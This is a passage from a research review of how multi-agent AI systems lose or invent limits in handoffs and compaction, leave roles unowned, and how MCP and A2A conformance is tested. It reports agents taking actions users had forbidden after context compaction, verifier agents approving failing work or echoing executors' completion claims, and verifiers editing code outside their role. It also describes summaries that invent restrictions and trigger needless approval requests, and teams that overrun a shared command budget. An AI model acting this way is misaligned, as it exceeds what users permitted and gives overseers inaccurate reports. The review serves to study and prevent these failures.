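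A judge model scored every limit in the handoffs as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0), and scored the necessary facts in the same way. In ordinary handoffs, three models averaged 0.88 to 0.95 for limits and at least 0.98 for facts. When the models had to fit the handoff into one 25-word sentence, their scores for limits fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while their scores for facts stayed at 0.97 or higher. The models dropped between 25% and 39% of the limits completely and none of the facts. The original transcripts averaged 29 words, so most of their content could have fit.

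Wang and colleagues marked limits in the transcript as instructions rather than background, but this made no consistent difference to whether models kept them.

The same imbalance appears in real work when an agent's context window fills up. Many harnesses then replace most of the history with a summary, a step known as compaction, so the agent in effect hands the job to itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can often reread its code from disk, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the risk that agents will then take actions the user explicitly forbade, and proposes a separate program to extract such instructions.

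Whether a receiving agent follows a limit also depends on how the limit is worded. Wang and colleagues gave receiving agents the same private fact with limits of different strength. With no limit, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs. It did so in 35 when told to "use discretion", in 6 when asked to consider not disclosing the fact, and in 2 when told plainly that the fact was confidential. The two other models showed the same sharp drop between "use discretion" and the request.

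But the receiver itself caused some of these leaks. In a control with no handoff, GPT-5-mini read the whole transcript, including the explicit limit, and still leaked in 20 of 48 outputs. After a handoff that contained an explicit limit, it leaked in only 2. A stronger model leaked in 1 of 48 outputs when it read the raw transcript, but it lost as many limits as the others when it wrote 25-word summaries. The handoff may therefore matter more as models improve, because a capable receiver obeys the limits it can see.

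### A correct field matters more than a structured one

A required field seems the obvious fix if vague prose is the problem. Wang and colleagues attached a list of permitted audiences to each fact and told the receiving agent to share the fact only with people on that list. With this setup, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked in 0 of 48 outputs.

The next experiment kept a structured format but corrupted its contents. When the meaning of the access lists was reversed, GPT-5-mini leaked information in 44 of 48 outputs, about as many as with no limit. A misspelled field name led to 23 leaks. Smaller errors did less harm: there were 2 or 3 leaks when 5% of the audience labels were wrong and 11 to 15 when 30% were. A schema check could catch the misspelled name of a required field, but it would accept a well-formed list that gives the wrong people access.

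The perfect lists came from the researchers' own annotations, so the results show how well a correct field works, but not whether an agent would fill it in correctly. An explicit sentence worked about as well as the list. In the same test, the three models leaked in 0, 1 and 1 of 48 outputs with the sentence, and in 0, 1 and 4 with the list. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim any advantage for typed lists over explicit prose.

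When models filled in the handoffs themselves, structure helped more in some cases than in others. The table gives the average survival of limits for the three models, first on the original scenarios and then on 493 recorded agent runs from PrivacyLens, an earlier privacy benchmark.

| Handoffs written by or from | Free text | Template with headed sections | Schema with typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
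| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.949 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.847 |
| PrivacyLens runs | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The schema did worse than free text for two of the three models. It did much better on the PrivacyLens runs, but its records there were longer than the original transcripts, while the free-text summaries were only about half as long. The headed template is a fairer comparison because it was nearly as short as the free text, and it clearly helped. A heading for restrictions may help by reminding the writer to include them.

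*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared handoff formats on tasks with exact answers. One agent read a request containing two mandatory requirements and wrote a handoff. Two worker agents then proposed settings, and a fourth agent made the final decision. The handoff was free text, a JSON record, or a list that paired each requirement with a quotation from the request and a condition that software could test. With the list, software checked the final decision, allowed one correction if it failed, and refused to act if it failed again. The results below are for the small model Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks with no attacker.

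| Handoff | Correct decision | Decision that broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| JSON record | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Agent's list, checked by software | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Correct list, checked by software | 60.4% | 0.0% | 39.6% |

Switching from free text to JSON prevented three bad decisions in 48. The check prevented far more, though mainly because the system refused to act. The zero in the last row is by design, since software with the correct requirements blocks any decision that breaks one. The agent's own lists contained 85.1% of the requirements, and only 70.4% of their entries were correct.

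For two larger models, the checked list did slightly worse than plain JSON. With gpt-oss-20b, the checked list led to bad decisions in 11.1% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for plain JSON. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, but the results suggest that an elaborate format can add errors when the agent has to translate each requirement into a formal condition.

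This evidence makes it harder to blame a failure on free text. To attribute the failure to a missing field, an investigator would have to show that the sender knew the right answer and would have given it if the field had existed.

### Summaries that invent rules

A sender can also add a condition that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had small open models write compaction summaries during tasks with a complete record of permissions. Of 2,138 summaries from new runs, 39 contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 15 contained a false approval. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and later withdrawn the approval, but the summary presented it as still valid.

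Chu restored each job to the moment of the summary and reran the next stage with the false sentence replaced by neutral filler. Across two sets of runs, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, but Chu combined the sets only after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

Removing an invented restriction from the summary helped much less than replacing it with the true permission. In the test planned in advance, agents requested confirmation in 126 of 148 runs when the summary included the false restriction. The number fell only to 119 when Chu replaced the restriction with filler, a difference that could easily be chance, but it fell to 43 when Chu replaced it with the true permission. Many of these summaries followed a rejected request for the wrong target, such as the wrong document, so removing the false restriction still left the next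 agent without the right target.

Some of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague rule rather than a careless sender. The system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval," which didn't specify the actions. Chu replaced it with one that required approval only where the rules or the user's request called for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The clearer rule works only where someone has written down every approval that is needed, and Chu did not test cases where nobody had.

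### When the sender has not worked it out

In the cases so far, the agent writing the handoff had the relevant fact somewhere in its context window. When work is unfinished, the agent may have only fragments, and it can't pass on what it doesn't yet know. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules are hidden. Each rule set fits into 300 characters, and all six models scored at least 4.6 out of 5 when the designer gave them the rules in such a note.

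Liu compared four ways of playing a game eight times:

- A single agent plays all eight times and remembers everything (M).
- Each play has a new agent, which gets the full record of earlier plays (F).
- Each new agent gets a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record (C).
- Each new agent gets a 300-character note, whose writer had only the previous note and its own play (R).

If the letters also stand for the average scores in the last four plays, the loss from the ordinary chain of notes splits into three parts:

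M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The loss has three parts, caused by changing agents, compressing the record once, and writing each note from the previous one. The table shows them for the ten games on which each model lost the most.

| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
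| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing agents caused no loss that Liu could reliably measure, and gpt-6-astra did slightly better with a fresh agent. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. Giving the writer the full record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol. These percentages come from each model's worst games, so they exaggerate the usual effect. Over all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol lost 0.64 points, and giving the writer the full record recovered 0.39 of them.

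Structuring the note did not help. When Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, it scored 1.57 on the hard games, compared with 1.65 with an ordinary note. A 1,500-character note raised the score to 3.83, probably because it had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain. A single play often didn't show enough to work out a rule, and no agent could combine lost observations with later ones.

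This is a limit of the sender, but it's odd to call it the sender's fault, because no writer left out a rule it knew. Together, the agents in the chain had seen enough evidence to work out many of the rules, since agents with the full record did so, but that evidence never reached the agent that needed it. By the criterion used so far, the exchange failed even though every agent followed the protocol.

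The repair changed what the writer was allowed to read, and no new field in the note could have fixed the problem. Liu recommends storing the raw record and writing each summary from it. This is easy for a team that runs all its own agents, but usually impossible for two companies that hide their agents' work from each other, so the same loss is harder to repair across an A2A connection.

### The same handoff suits some receivers and not others

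KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared handoff formats. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests for the solution. A second agent continued from the same files with either no further information, the complete log of earlier work, a free-text note, or a structured note with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty.

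| Model that continued Qwen's work | Files only | Full log | Free note | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved. Free and structured notes never differed by more than 1.2 points. Only Devstral, the weakest of the three with files alone, clearly solved more tasks when given either kind of note. The savings in effort were larger and more consistent than the gains in success rate. Notes reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 46%, and full logs by 57% to 59%. An agent without a note could often still solve the task, but it first had to repeat tests and work out why files had changed.

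KC and Budathoki told the receiving agents to treat the handoff as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it. Sun and colleagues told their executors the opposite. An error in a note is less dangerous when the receiver can check it against the files, so these results are weak evidence about approvals, which a receiver often can't look up.

The full log gave the best results in this experiment, but Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Handoff Tax* that it can also do harm. They switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through SWE-bench tasks, always kept the edited files, and varied how much of the earlier history the new model saw. The weaker models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the stronger ones were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

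| Switch | Full history | Summary by the sender | Summary by the receiver | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 69.2% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 67.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 65.6% | 66.8% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 81.0% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 75.4% |

In both families, the stronger model solved the most tasks without the weaker model's history, while the weaker model solved the fewest without the stronger one's. Passing on the full history was especially poor value when Opus took over from Haiku, at $1.61 per task. Opus working alone from the start cost $0.72 and solved 79.2%. Ganz and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise, but the reversal appears in both families.

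An ideal agent can ignore useless information, so receiving more can't hurt it. If a strong model does worse after reading a weak model's mistakes, the receiver is therefore at fault under the strict criterion, even though the easiest remedy is to send less. The exchange may be at fault when a weak model does worse without the history, but a better agent could often have continued from the files and task description, which were still available.

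How much is lost also depends on the task. When Sol took over from Luna with the full history, it recovered only 36% of its advantage over Luna on programming tasks, but 95.8% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Search results stay useful whoever found them, but a failed attempt to fix a bug can mislead the next agent. To find out whether a handoff caused a failure, an investigator should therefore repair the message and rerun the same task with the same receiving model, because a format that fails with one model or task may work well with another.

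## Unclear roles and missing owners

A complete message can still leave unclear which agent has to act on it. Every agent in Lyon may receive the message that finance must approve the booking, but if the rules don't specify which of them must request the approval, perhaps none of them will.

### Four parts of a role

A role has four parts, and a protocol can state each of them or leave it out.

| Part of the role | In Lyon | What can happen if the rules leave it out |
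|---|---|---|
| Task | Who looks for a room? | Two agents do the same work, or neither does |
| Authority to act | Who may sign the contract? | An agent signs without permission |
| Power to stop others | Who can halt the booking, and who can lift the halt? | An agent objects and the booking goes ahead |
| Duty to act next | Who has to ask finance? | Each agent leaves it to the other |

A title such as "reviewer" covers at most the first part. It doesn't specify whether the reviewer can block a release or only comment on it. The last part is the easiest to overlook because a handoff seems to cover it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes handoff from communication: "Communication shares information; handoff transfers operational responsibility." But a handoff can transfer responsibility for booking a room without transferring responsibility for asking finance.

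Suppose a developer tells the researcher to recommend a room, list any conditions and leave everything after that to the executor. The developer tells the executor to book the recommended room, and adds that recommendations arrive ready to book. The researcher recommends Salle Bellecour and notes that finance has to approve. It doesn't contact finance, because its job ends with the recommendation. The executor reads the note, assumes finance has already approved because recommendations are supposed to arrive ready to book, and books the room. Both agents followed a fair reading of their instructions, but neither asked finance. Each instruction looks fine by itself, so a developer would have to read them together to find the gap.

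A2A makes some roles and owners clear. An Agent Card describes an agent's tasks, and when a remote agent pauses with "input required", the client has to act next. But A2A gives no agent the power to stop another, so a message such as "block" doesn't by itself stop the agent that receives it.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, handoffs that left approval to someone downstream led to a forbidden action more than half the time. But when they restored everything in damaged handoffs except the owner's name, executors chose no forbidden action in 128 runs. An agent will usually respect a clear stop even if it doesn't know who can lift it, so the missing name is then more likely to cause delay than harm.

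### A budget that no agent held

Some limits apply to a whole team, so an agent that looks only at its own work can't tell when the team has reached them. Heng tested one such limit on a task from the benchmark in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 command runs.

| Set-up | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
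| Team that could see the running count | 4 of 5 |
| Software that refused every command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Software that gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29. When the software enforced the budget, every trial stopped at exactly 20 commands, with between 1 and 32 attempts refused. The teams still made about as much progress on the task as before (0.874 versus 0.860, out of 1).

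The sample is very small: five trials per set-up, all on one task with one model. Even so, the difference between seeing the count and having software enforce the limit is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024), and four of five teams again exceeded the limit in a second set of trials with a live counter. A visible count did not reliably restrain this model, but these results can't establish how often other teams would exceed the limit.

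Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner and that giving agents information about it is not enough. But the two kinds of overrun differ. In the ordinary team, no agent could see the total and none was responsible for tracking it, so the role was missing. An agent with the counter could tell that the limit had been reached. Three agents acting at the same moment might exceed it by one or two commands, but not by nine. If stopping at 20 was a valid choice, the agents with the counter chose wrongly. Software enforcement prevented both failures, so its success can't be used to distinguish them.

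The software also has to count what the budget actually limits. In an earlier set of 27 runs, a guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit applied to shell commands. The teams issued 22 to 67 commands.

### When nobody checks the whole

Software can count commands, but it can't easily judge whether a medical program is safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to hard-to-judge goals like safety when a team of agents takes over a job from a single agent.

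In the main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Each team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, who each built one. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. Most combinations of model and set-up had about 30 runs.

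Teams built less cautious programs than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would behave.

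Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, controlling for these behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because they weren't randomly assigned. In the recommender task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap there.

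The next table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, from several changes to the ordinary team. The last row shows what a single agent achieved.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

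The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the finished system and who could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work and gave each coder a copy along with their module. Only the lead and the specification together worked reliably. The lead alone did well on sepsis but made no clear difference to the recommender, and the specification alone gave modest, uneven help. Group chat helped only some models. Review by separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

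Telling every coder that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap. Like the safety lead, those coders were allowed to fix problems in any module. The main difference was that the lead was solely responsible, so it had no colleague to leave the problem to.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification worked by making the coders more cautious within their own modules. It did not make agents more likely to test the finished sepsis program, and the three behaviours explained only 6% of its effect.

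Heng argues that a manager agent can't replace software that enforces a limit, because a manager sees only part of the state and can't refuse another agent's action. The success of a safety lead doesn't seem to contradict this, since the lead could run the whole program and repair any part of it before delivery, so Heng's objection hardly applies. With a command budget, however, something has to block the 21st command before it runs.

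All five models came from Anthropic, so models from other companies may respond differently. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above a single agent's, and also adding a specification raised them further.

### Clearer roles in ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks they had used to build MAST. One was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. They first rewrote the role prompts. The chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, so the new prompts let only the more senior agent end a conversation. The researchers also told the verifier to look for task-specific edge cases. In a separate trial, they changed the team's structure so that work went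 back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the others had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

| ChatDev version | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% |
| Clearer role prompts | 34.4% |
| Changed team structure | 40.6% |

The gains amount to three and five extra tasks out of 32, so chance could account for part of them. In AG2, a framework tested on math problems, clearer prompts raised accuracy by about five points, but the new team structure clearly helped with only one of two models.

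Cemri and colleagues consider these repairs insufficient because even the best version of ChatDev failed on most tasks, and they call for deeper changes to how such systems are built. Both ChatDev repairs changed the rule about who may end the work, so the trials suggest that this rule matters at least as much as how well each agent understands its job.

### Protocol fault or badly written prompt

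Developers usually write roles into prompts, so almost any unclear role can look like a bad prompt. The important distinction is between a gap between agents and a gap within one agent's instructions.

An unclear role is a protocol fault if the shared rules don't assign a necessary part of it, or assign that part to two agents that can contradict each other. It is a prompt fault if the shared rules assign that part clearly but the agent's own prompt omits or garbles it. If the rules and the prompt are both clear and the agent does something else, the agent is at fault.

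| Shared rules | Executor's prompt | What happened | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to ask finance | Book the recommended room | It booked without approval | the protocol |
| Planner and executor each have the final say on signing | Sign when you think it right | It signed after the planner said no | the protocol |
| The executor has to ask finance | Book the recommended room | It booked without approval | the prompt |
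| The executor has to ask finance | Ask finance, then book | It booked without asking | the executor |

Many teams have no shared rules apart from the prompts, so the prompts together serve as the protocol for roles, and an investigator has to read them side by side. If a prompt is confusing on its own, it is badly written. The protocol is at fault if every prompt is clear and the gap appears only when they are combined, as with the researcher and the executor. By this standard, Cemri and colleagues fixed a protocol fault when they settled who could end a conversation, even though they did it by editing prompts. Their advice to the verifier about edge cases fixed a prompt. They made both changes together, so we can't tell from the three extra tasks which one mattered.

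The aliasing criterion has to be extended here, because it applies to one agent's action at a time. A coder that finishes its module and doesn't test the whole program has done nothing invalid. The failure is that no agent ran that test. The rest of the argument for blaming a protocol still applies, because everyone followed the rules and a workable extra rule would have made the failure much less likely. Naming a safety lead was such a rule for the sepsis teams.

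The gap was in the design of those teams, because their rules did not require the manager to find an owner for every requirement. If they had, the manager would be to blame, since it divided the work during the run and could have appointed a lead without being told to.

### Agents that knew their role and ignored it

An agent that has a clear role but doesn't keep to it is the hardest case for this distinction. In TeamBench, the verifier is supposed to judge the executor's work, not change it. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in prompts with teams whose software permissions enforced them. Over 400 valid runs, pass rates did not differ significantly. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt defined their role, and 72 times when permissions enforced it. The prompt-only teams also shared a message history, so permissions may not explain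 the whole difference. Enforcement also didn't keep every agent to its role. Executors, which had only a summary of the requirements under enforcement, took up planning 416 times, compared with 261 times in the prompt-only teams.

A verifier that rewrites the code breaks a clear rule, so the fault lies with the verifier. Permissions would have prevented many of these attempts, but the rule was clear without them. *Maat* (2026) describes software that checks agents' output against their declared roles at each handoff, although public evidence for that check is still limited.

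Verifiers also misused their power to stop other agents. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the benchmark's tests, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The figure falls to 22.3% if the many runs without a verdict are counted as non-approvals. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the executor's evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. They already had the full requirements and read access to the evidence, so a better message or a clearer role would not have given them anything they lacked.

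Researchers can test whether a role description was clear enough by keeping its wording and changing the model. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, trained two small models to keep to their ChatDev roles. The rate at which agents overstepped their roles fell from 46.4% to 8.4% with Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% with Llama. The descriptions must have been clear enough for a trained model to follow, which suggests that the agents were at fault. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the training conversations may have taught the models what a vague description was supposed to mean.

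Task success rose much less, from 67.7% to 69.1% with Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% with Llama, so most of the overstepping did not decide the outcome. Disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5% of the labels in MAST. An investigator who finds that an agent overstepped its role still has to show that this caused the failure. A verifier that repairs the code and then approves it may well deliver a working program, but nobody else has checked the repair.

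## Testing software against the specification

The software that carries the messages can cause an unwanted booking even when the specification is sound and every agent keeps to its role. Developers can look for such faults through conformance testing, which does not require running a language model. They send a program messages, compare its responses with what the specification requires, and record each difference.

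### From a rule to a verdict

Specifications usually state their rules with capitalised words. MUST and MUST NOT mark absolute requirements, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT allow exceptions for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Other rules appear only in the schema.

In MCP's schema, a tool call must contain the tool's name but can omit the arguments. To test a booking server against this rule, a developer could write a small program that sends the server a complete `book_room` call with the ID 7. The program records the response and passes the server if the response contains the same ID and a result.

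This shows only that the server can handle a correct call. A server that accepted every message would pass too. To find out whether the server enforces the rule, the program has to send a message that breaks it, such as a call with no tool name:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "venue": "Salle Bellecour" }
  }
}
```

The server should respond with an error. If it returns a result or stops responding, it fails.

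Tests with forbidden messages are more useful to an investigator than tests with only valid ones. Suppose the Lyon schema had required the approval field. If the library rejected test records without that field, it probably didn't let such a record through to the executor. If its developers tested it only with complete records, their results don't rule out that it let an incomplete one through.

Some rules can be tested only by comparing the software's output with a known answer. The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file would have passed any format check, because a number in pound-force seconds looks like a number in newton-seconds. To catch the error, a tester would have had to run the program on a thruster firing of known impulse and compare the figure in the file with the correct value in newton-seconds.

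To reach a verdict, a test also needs a rule that can be read only one way. If two careful readers disagree about whether a response is correct, nobody can write the check, but they have found an underspecified rule before any agent encounters it.

### The official MCP suite

MCP's maintainers publish a test suite for servers and clients. The suite tests a server by connecting to it as a client, and tests a client by starting it and exchanging messages with it. Each scenario covers one situation, such as connecting or calling a tool, and applies one or more checks to the messages. The suite includes a sample client that omits required fields, so developers can see what a failure looks like.

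The suite was built mainly for SDKs. In September, Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, introduced a hosted version that companies can use to test their deployed clients and servers.

A test run can succeed even if the program fails some checks. The documentation of Plain, a web framework with its own MCP server, describes a file of checks that the server does not yet pass. The test script gives this file to the suite on every run as a list of expected failures. This is a sensible way to notice new problems, but anyone who relies on the result should also read the list.

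### A test for every new rule

For a long time, nothing kept the test suite up to date with the specification. A change to MCP starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Once a proposal was final, SDK developers implemented it from the English text, and tests came later or not at all. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* (SEP-2484) says of turning that text into code that "every translation is an opportunity for drift". When tests were written, they sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently.

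SEP-2484 requires tests before an accepted proposal that changes observable behaviour can become final. Observable behaviour means anything the other side of a connection can detect. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the suite must have a scenario for the proposal, and a sample implementation must pass it. The proposal also needs a traceability file, which matches every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in its specification section to a check or gives a reason for having none.

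For an imaginary proposal about bookings, the file might contain these entries:

| Rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| A server MUST reject a booking without an approval status | a check that sends such a booking |
| A server SHOULD return the cancellation terms | a check that gives a warning if they are missing |
| A client MUST show the user the price before booking | excluded, because the messages don't show what the user saw |

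The last entry matters for approvals because the messages often don't show whether a program followed the rules about what a person sees or agrees to, so it can break those rules and still pass every check.

The proposal's sponsor confirms that the file is complete, and the suite's maintainers review the test. The file also makes gaps visible. In SEP-2484's example, a proposal has ten MUST rules and eight exclusions, which suggests that either the rules are hard to test or whoever wrote the tests stopped early.

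The record of what has been tested needs some upkeep. In a May 2026 change, Model Context Protocol (2026) moved two rules for authorization servers to the excluded list. Twelve rules from another proposal became "tested" once the identifiers of their checks matched those in the file.

If a test conflicts with the specification, the test counts as a bug. An implementer who thinks a test is wrong can dispute it by citing the specification, and if there is no agreement on what the text means, MCP's core maintainers decide. This process can expose and settle underspecified rules, but only if someone notices the conflict.

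The policy doesn't apply to proposals that were already final, so older rules may still have no check. It also doesn't require any SDK to implement a proposal before the proposal becomes final. A check can count as covering a rule even if it never sends a message that breaks that rule. Carleton notes that revision 2026-07-28 was the first to come under the policy. According to Plain, in July the scenarios for that revision existed only in early test versions of the suite.

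### A2A's test kits

A2A has two official test kits. The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) checks an agent against the specification, and the Integration Test Kit (ITK) tests whether different SDKs work together.

The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes the kit for version 0.3. Testing begins with the Agent Card. The kit skips the streaming tests unless the card declares that the agent can stream updates, in which case they are mandatory. If the card lists several connection types, the kit performs the same operations over each and checks that the results and error codes match. An agent that fails any mandatory test is non-compliant.

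For version 1.0, SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a copy of the kit's instructions, states that breaking a MUST rule blocks compatibility, while breaking a SHOULD rule is only recorded. The kit skips MAY features that the agent does not declare.

Testing only what an agent declares is fair, but it favors agents that declare less, since they face fewer tests. The tests also cover only technical capabilities. An agent's card may list a skill such as booking rooms in Lyon, but Ghumare points out that A2A defines a skill only by names, tags and examples. The kit can check that the entry has the right fields, but it has no rule for deciding whether the agent can book a room.

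The A2A Project's *ITK* describes test software of the same name that sends one instruction through a chain of agents built with different SDKs and versions. The software plans a route that uses every connection between the agents exactly once in each direction, so four agents pass the instruction on twelve times. The last agent's answer travels back along the chain, and the software checks that the trace is complete.

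The TCK is closer to a conformance suite for A2A than the ITK is, although Ghumare calls the ITK the closest thing A2A has to one. Two SDKs whose developers misread a rule in the same way would still work together and pass the ITK. The ITK also sends mostly valid messages, and stricter schema checks and tests of error handling are still listed as future work. It has stable reference agents only for Python and Go.

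Such testing is still useful, as the Java SDK shows. In January 2026, WildFly's *A2A Java SDK for Jakarta 1.0.0.Alpha1 is released* (2026) reported that the library's Jakarta version passed the tests inherited from the main Java library but not the TCK, which was changing to support A2A 1.0. By June, Quarkus reported that the main library conformed on all three connection types. Testing with the ITK after the last pre-release had led to further fixes, including one for events lost when an agent sent several in quick succession.

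### Two correct programs that can't talk

Programs that each follow a specification may still not work together if they follow different versions of it. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tested old and new clients against three servers.

| Client | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, default settings | 1.0 server with support for 0.3 switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | works | fails | works |
| 1.0 | works | works | works |

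The one failure came from the Agent Card. Version 1.0 moved the agent's web address into a list of interfaces, so the old client could not find the `url` field and stopped with an error before sending any message. Each program read or wrote cards as its own version required, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. The fault was the decision to upgrade the server without enabling the old format.

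Ordinary mistakes are also common in cards. Ghumare writes that the first bug is almost always in the card, and recommends the A2A Inspector, a web tool that displays an agent's messages with a validation report. API Evangelist (2026), a consultancy on programming interfaces, looked for cards on 20,185 hosts in July and found 65 providers that had one. Only 10 of the 65 passed every structural check for version 1.0, and another 14 came close. The rate is much higher in the larger list from APIs.io, where 258 of 421 providers conform. The result seems to depend heavily on which cards and checks a survey includes.

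### Rules that the SDKs do not enforce

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of conformance so far, compares MCP's specification with the code of its official Python and TypeScript SDKs. If an SDK doesn't enforce a rule, every program built on it has the same gap unless its developer adds a check.

They define the conformance gap of an implementation I as a set:

Gap(I) = (Cₛ \ V) ∪ (C_b \ V)

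Cₛ is the set of structural rules, which come from the schema and apply to single messages. C_b is the set of behavioural rules, which come from the text and can depend on earlier messages. V is the set of rules that I enforces. The backslash means "without".

One structural rule concerns sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host's model to write something. The server can include a preference called `costPriority`, which indicates how much a low price matters when the host chooses a model. The schema limits it to numbers from 0 to 1:

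```json
"costPriority": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
```

The Python SDK turns this into a field in its own data model:

```python
costPriority: float | None = None
```

This line accepts any number or none, because the specification's limits were not carried over into it. When Sun, Liu and colleagues gave the SDK the value 1001.0, the SDK accepted it. A host that weighs cost against other preferences might then decide on cost alone. The server that wrote 1001.0 broke the rule first, but the SDK should have caught the error. The TypeScript SDK enforces the limits, so the specification was clear enough to implement.

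A behavioural rule can forbid a message that would be fine in another conversation. An MCP server can ask the user for information through a form or by sending them to a web address. If a client supports only forms, the server must not send it a web address request. The SDK function that was supposed to prevent this checked only whether the client accepted requests for user information, not which type it accepted. No check of a single message could find this mistake, because the request itself is correctly formed.

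### How MCPGuard searches for gaps

MCPGuard uses different methods to find structural and behavioural gaps. For structural rules, it lists every limit in the schema and looks for a matching limit in the SDK's data models, without using a language model. It then tests each apparent gap by giving the SDK a message built to break the rule.

For behavioural rules, it collects sentences with words such as MUST and picks out SDK functions that seem related to each. GPT-5.5 checks the functions against the rule three times, and a vote across the three results decides whether the code leaves out a necessary check. A further step examines the surrounding code and, where possible, replays the forbidden sequence of messages.

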